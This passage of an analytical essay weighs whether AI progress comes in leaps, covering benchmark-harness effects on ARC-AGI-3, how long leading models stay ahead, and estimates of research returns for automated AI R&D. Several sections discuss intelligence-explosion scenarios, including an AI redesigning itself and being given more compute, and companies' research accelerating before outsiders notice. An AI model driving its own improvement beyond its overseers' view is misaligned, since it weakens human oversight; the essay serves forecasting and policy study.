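A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time, with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part.

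OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized instead of deleting. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

Astra scored 99.9 percent when ARC Prize ran it with similar settings. It scored 96.7 percent with those settings even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the effort setting.

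Better software also helped an older model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. If so, a July model already had most of the ability the test was designed to detect. Part of Astra's advantage was managing with poor notes, which is useful but a smaller advance than the doubling of the score suggests.

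*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a small project whose system scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, running for nine hours on one graphics processor with no internet connection. That is twice Sol's official score, although on different games and under different rules. Specialised methods can still beat general models on a test that the large companies haven't yet concentrated on.

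ARC-AGI-3 was also a new target in March. In Christiano's terms, hardly anybody had yet tried to improve this measure, so a rapid rise is no great surprise. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning without having been given it. The foundation published 25 of the new games, which would help anyone who wanted to make more. But the official scores come from 55 games it has kept private, so a model can't simply have memorised them.

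There was probably a real gain in ability. With OpenAI's preferred settings, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and ARC Prize calls it a "noticeable step-function change". ARC Prize also says Astra isn't proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. The change was less obvious elsewhere. On a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as the model it replaced.

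A broad index can also be too smooth, because averaging hides a leap in one ability. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ. The size of an IQ point depends on the statistical model, and a rise from 85 to 100 need not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 115 to 130. The ECI's steady trend is good evidence against a leap in all abilities at once, but much weaker evidence against a leap in one ability that turns out to matter.

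### How long do leads last?

If one company had found something that others couldn't match, it should have stayed ahead for a long time. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

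These figures exaggerate the turnover between companies. In eight of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's list of record-holders, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. OpenAI held the lead for about 80 percent of the period and lost it only to Anthropic and Google. Some changes were also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

The same list can be used to estimate roughly how much of AI's progress comes in large steps. From GPT-4 to June 2026, the best score rose by 36 points. The releases of o1-mini and o1 contributed almost 13 of those points, or 35 percent, and no other release contributed more than 3.2. So one new method accounts for about a third of the rise, even before counting the faster growth that followed. Most of the progress still came in small steps, as Christiano would expect, but a share this large makes his view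 harder to defend than a share of 10 percent would.

Companies that publish their models for anyone to download are also close behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The lag depends on how it is measured, because the average gap of 8 points would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year.

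We should expect short leads in a crowded field. Several companies have similar computers, hire from the same pool of researchers and try similar ideas, so whoever finishes the latest training run is briefly ahead. Once a company shows that a new method works, the others know what to look for. Although OpenAI didn't publish the details of how it trained o1, its lead lasted only a few months.

But we should also expect short leads if nearly everybody is pursuing the same approach. In the earlier model, the forty-eight groups refining one method would keep overtaking each other by small margins, and the list of record-holders would change as often as the real one. The list wouldn't show how close the two groups looking for other methods were to a fourfold gain. The narrowing of AI research since 2017 makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

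Copying also takes time, and whether four months is short depends on what the leader can do in that time. A company that is 16 months ahead on the ECI can sell a better product until its rivals catch up. Four months might be plenty if a leap gave one company an AI far beyond human ability, as Yudkowsky fears.

### Which results would count for each side?

The ECI is a reasonable place to look for a general leap because its trend is clear enough to forecast. Epoch AI extends the trend to about 170 at the end of 2026, and gives a 90 percent chance that a model setting a new record then would score between 166 and 176. A model that scored 184 would be a year ahead of the trend. That would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view if the gain came from a method that few groups were pursuing and the developer hadn't spent much more than its rivals. If the same score came from a training run ten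 times as large as anyone else's, it would mostly be evidence about budgets, not unexplored approaches.

The time rivals take to catch up would be a second piece of evidence. If several well-funded companies knew that a method worked and still needed more than a year to match it, they had probably not been exploring anything similar. Rivals matched reasoning models in far less than a year, so reasoning models don't provide this evidence.

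Christiano's view would gain support if the next new method produced a gain similar to that of reasoning models, or smaller. That would mean a first version that raises scores by a few points, comes from a company already near the front, and is matched by rivals within a few months. A single case would be weak evidence, since Yudkowsky also expects most of AI's history to look like this. Five or six in a row, including at least one that companies regarded as a fundamental change of approach, would be much harder for him to explain.

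Among single tests, the best evidence of a sudden gain would come from one that companies aren't training for. If a new method suddenly doubled scores on WeirdML, under the same rules and with the same harness as before, that would be more convincing than the leap on ARC-AGI-3, because neither a new target nor better software could explain it. It would count against Christiano's view only if many people had already been trying to improve the measured ability, or if the method quickly proved to be worth a great deal of money.

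## Would AI systems that do research escape diminishing returns?

In the industries economists have studied, people did the research, so effort could grow only as fast as employers could find and pay skilled people. Chip firms took 43 years to increase their effort 18-fold. If AI systems did the research, a laboratory could add researchers by running more copies, or by running each copy with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly fall in training computation, which amounts to a halving about every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use. If the computation needed to run an AI researcher fell equally fast, a fixed set of computers could support 18 times as many AI researchers after about 19 months.

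A trend can break when its causes change. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites an example from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that high inflation went with low unemployment. When America's central bank tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Yudkowsky thinks that Moore's law depends on human engineers much as that relationship depended on people's expectations.

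### Minds a million times faster

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same pace after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine intelligence would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that improving chips might get harder at the same rate as machines got better at it. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match.

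He asks us to imagine minds that think a million times as fast as ours. He thinks this should be physically possible, because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and 21 hours would give them as much time to think as we would have between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. It would be odd to expect them to need the usual 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

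This is a good argument against assuming that a trend will continue at the same pace per year, but it doesn't establish how much faster progress would be, because the speed-up applies only to thinking. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 12 months of thinking and six months of building and testing. Minds a million times as fast would still need six months to build and test the chips, so progress would be three times as fast.

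### Mediocre before great

Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he expects AI to speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, and only later radically. Growth would eventually run away, but people would see it accelerate first.

Yudkowsky agreed that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became good at it, but he doubted that this stage would last long. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution. By analogy, he thought the mediocre stage of AI might last a month. He also repeated his comparison with a nuclear reactor, in which a tiny increase in the multiplication factor turns a reaction that dies out into one that explodes.

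In a published chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky described how the mediocre stage might pass without much warning. In his scenario, a laboratory uses an AI to help with a dozen smaller projects. The lab then has the next version work on its own design, likes the result, and gives it ten times as much computing power. He added that humans have experienced nothing similar, because we can't read our own source code or test changes on copies of ourselves.

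Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found the reactor comparison confusing because neutrons escape from a reactor, but an AI doesn't lose the improvements it has made. He preferred to imagine a man who can edit his own brain and spends a year finding a way to add one point to his IQ. The second point might take longer, because he has used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is slightly cleverer.

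As Alexander reads him, Christiano thought the loop had already begun with Codex, an early AI tool for programmers, and in a broader sense with all human economic progress. In September 2023, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, said in a talk at Anthropic that AI was already producing minor speed-ups in AI research. Three years later, AI systems still needed people to step in on some tasks. So the mediocre stage has lasted much longer than a month, as Christiano expected, though its last part could still be short.

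### When would progress accelerate?

Davidson gave a simple example of how AI research could speed up or slow down. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the discoveries in them halve the computation needed to run it. The same computers can now run two AI researchers. If the next halving takes four papers, they need two months. If it takes eight papers, they need four months. Research became harder in both cases, but progress sped up in the first and slowed down in the second.

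Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. The returns to research, r, tell us whether it does. Performance doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort, so the effort needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) from one doubling of performance to the next. Twice as many AI researchers share the work, which gives

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

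With an r of 2, the next doubling takes 41 percent more research but only 71 percent as long. With an r of 0.5, it takes four times as much research and twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three go as follows:

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
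| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | 2.6 years | 4 years | 15 years |

Returns diminish even when r is 2. The fourth doubling takes 2.8 times as much research as the first, but eight times as many AI researchers are working on it. The acceleration can come entirely from ordinary improvements, without a sudden leap.

If r stayed at 2, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into the first 41 months. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when AI research would start to level off.

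Progress can also be very fast even as it slows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson guess that this is roughly as fast as AI improves today from software, hardware and spending combined.

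The condition also exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. He claimed that if chips got harder to improve at a regular rate steep enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have achieved exponential progress. That is true of a fixed number of engineers, but the number of researchers has grown exponentially. Growing effort can produce steady exponential progress even when r is well below 1, as in the American economy, where r is about 0.3. Chips, with an r of about 5, fit his argument much better.

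All these calculations assume that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, that r stays constant, and that nobody has to wait for experiments or training. They also assume that better software increases the number of AI researchers in proportion to the improvement. This is reasonable for software that lets an AI run on less compute, but it is less clear how to count software that makes an AI more capable. A more capable AI might do the work of two older ones, or it might have ideas that a million older ones would never have had.

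The times in the table also don't account for duplication. Chan and colleagues include it with the same growth equation that economists apply to chips. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to performance A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates when λ, which allows for duplication, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas run out, or equivalently when r = λ ÷ β is above 1.

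### Estimates of r for AI software

Nobody has observed a laboratory run entirely by AI, so researchers estimate r from work done by people. They measure how quickly the computation needed for a task has fallen and compare that with the growth in the number of researchers. Forethought's report collects the following estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
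| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error from limited data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer algorithms in general | 4 |

The last figure is very rough. The typical kind of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year.

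Eth and Davidson then adjusted these estimates. The AI figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better prompting. Accounting for each might double r, so their best guess was between 1 and 4. But computing power also grew during the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. For a laboratory with fixed hardware, they lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2. They thought acceleration was "at least decently likely", but that range includes values of r at which progress would slow down as well as values at which it would speed up.

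Chan and colleagues rely on a later study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which measured effort by the number of people publishing in a field. Its central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, AI software would be improving ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

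The calculation uses a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect it to less than double the rate, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The high value may partly reflect computing resources that grew along with the number of researchers. With the same r but a λ of 1, each doubling would take 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The timing is therefore sensitive to the assumptions, but if r is about 1.4, lowering λ to 1 doesn't prevent the acceleration.

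The choice of measure is a more serious problem. The estimates mostly concern the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the computation each one uses. Training and running needn't become more efficient at the same rate or have the same r. The comparison with chips is also imprecise, because the chip estimate counts spending on equipment as research effort. An estimate that counted only labour, as is appropriate here, would be lower.

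### Waiting for experiments

Davidson considered the need for experiments the strongest objection to rapid acceleration. AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and extra researchers help little if they are all waiting for the same computers.

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but the number of experiments may still not keep up with the number of AI researchers. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a year, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run, and its software then becomes twice as efficient. If tests of the old size are still informative, it can now run 200 a year. But the laboratory's best model has also, in effect, doubled in size. If tests have to grow in proportion, the laboratory can still run only 100 a year, even though it has twice as many AI researchers.

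According to Chan and colleagues, a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that software alone probably couldn't sustain an explosion in the second case. The data were limited, and it isn't clear which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but small tests would have greatly understated the Transformer's advantage.

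AI systems that do research might also waste fewer experiments. Davidson points out that some runs fail because of subtle bugs, and that others continue for days after the answer is clear because nobody is watching. Work on prompting and on the tools around a model needs few large experiments. These savings would help, but eliminating wasted experiments is a one-time gain.

### Training time and duplication

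Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each new model could be at most twice as good as the last and always took three months to train, progress could not exceed one doubling every three months, however many AI systems the laboratory had doing research.

A laboratory could respond by training for less time and accepting a smaller performance gain. In Davidson's example, researchers have made training 10,000 times as efficient. They could train for three months and get the full benefit, or for one month and get a 3,333-fold improvement. When software improves that quickly, the laboratory does better to take the smaller gain and start again sooner. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it. But the trade works well only if efficiency is already rising very fast, so it is less useful at the beginning.

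Duplication could be worse than in the past because the number of researchers might rise abruptly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models on one set of AI research tasks used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, so those computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

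Economists have tested their growth equations mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year, so we know very little about what happens when the number of researchers jumps from thousands to millions. Some problems have to be solved in order, and extra researchers can't start on one step until the previous step is finished. If the sudden growth halved λ and left β unchanged, an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow.

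Copies of one AI system may also approach research in the same way. In the model of fifty research groups, adding groups that shared the same approach did not help find the neglected idea. A million copies with the same training could also miss such ideas, unless the laboratory assigns some of them to unpopular ones. That would be much easier than persuading human researchers to risk their careers.

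### Better chips as a second loop

Hardware won't stay fixed in practice, and better chips would let a laboratory run more AI researchers. In a July 2026 paper cited by Chan and colleagues, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study the two loops together. They find that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, lead to explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

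For example, suppose the r for software is 0.7. Software progress would slow if it relied only on its own gains, but better chips would keep allowing more AI researchers to run, which could more than offset the slowdown. The chip loop is much slower, because companies need years to build chip factories and data centres. The paper's result is also theoretical, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation.

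### Inside the laboratories in 2026

Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also says that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Google reports that its staff use AI for almost all work that involves coding. The companies produced these figures themselves and have an interest in making their models appear advanced.

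We can't work out how much faster research has become from the share of code AI writes or the share of work it does. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours out of every 100 writing code, and AI reduces that to four. The same work now takes 64 hours, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast, even though AI writes nearly all the code. Almost all of the remaining time goes to choosing problems, waiting for experiments and interpreting results, which still take 60 hours.

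The remaining work also includes tasks that AI still does badly. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. An automated system also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than for the main programme.

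Chan and colleagues also cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and co-authors. It examines when AI could keep accelerating AI progress even if human staff and computing power stopped growing. As Chan and colleagues read it, the productivity gains from automation hadn't yet reached that point, though newer systems were probably getting close.

The public record is consistent with this. While AI's share of Anthropic's code rose steeply, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept climbing at about the same rate as before. AI may still have helped by offsetting the growing difficulty of research. Published scores also lag behind research inside the companies, because a model released in June reflects work done months earlier.

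Outsiders could estimate r much better if companies disclosed how they divide their research spending between staff, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this. Companies use their best systems internally first, so without such reports a company's research could speed up considerably before outsiders noticed.
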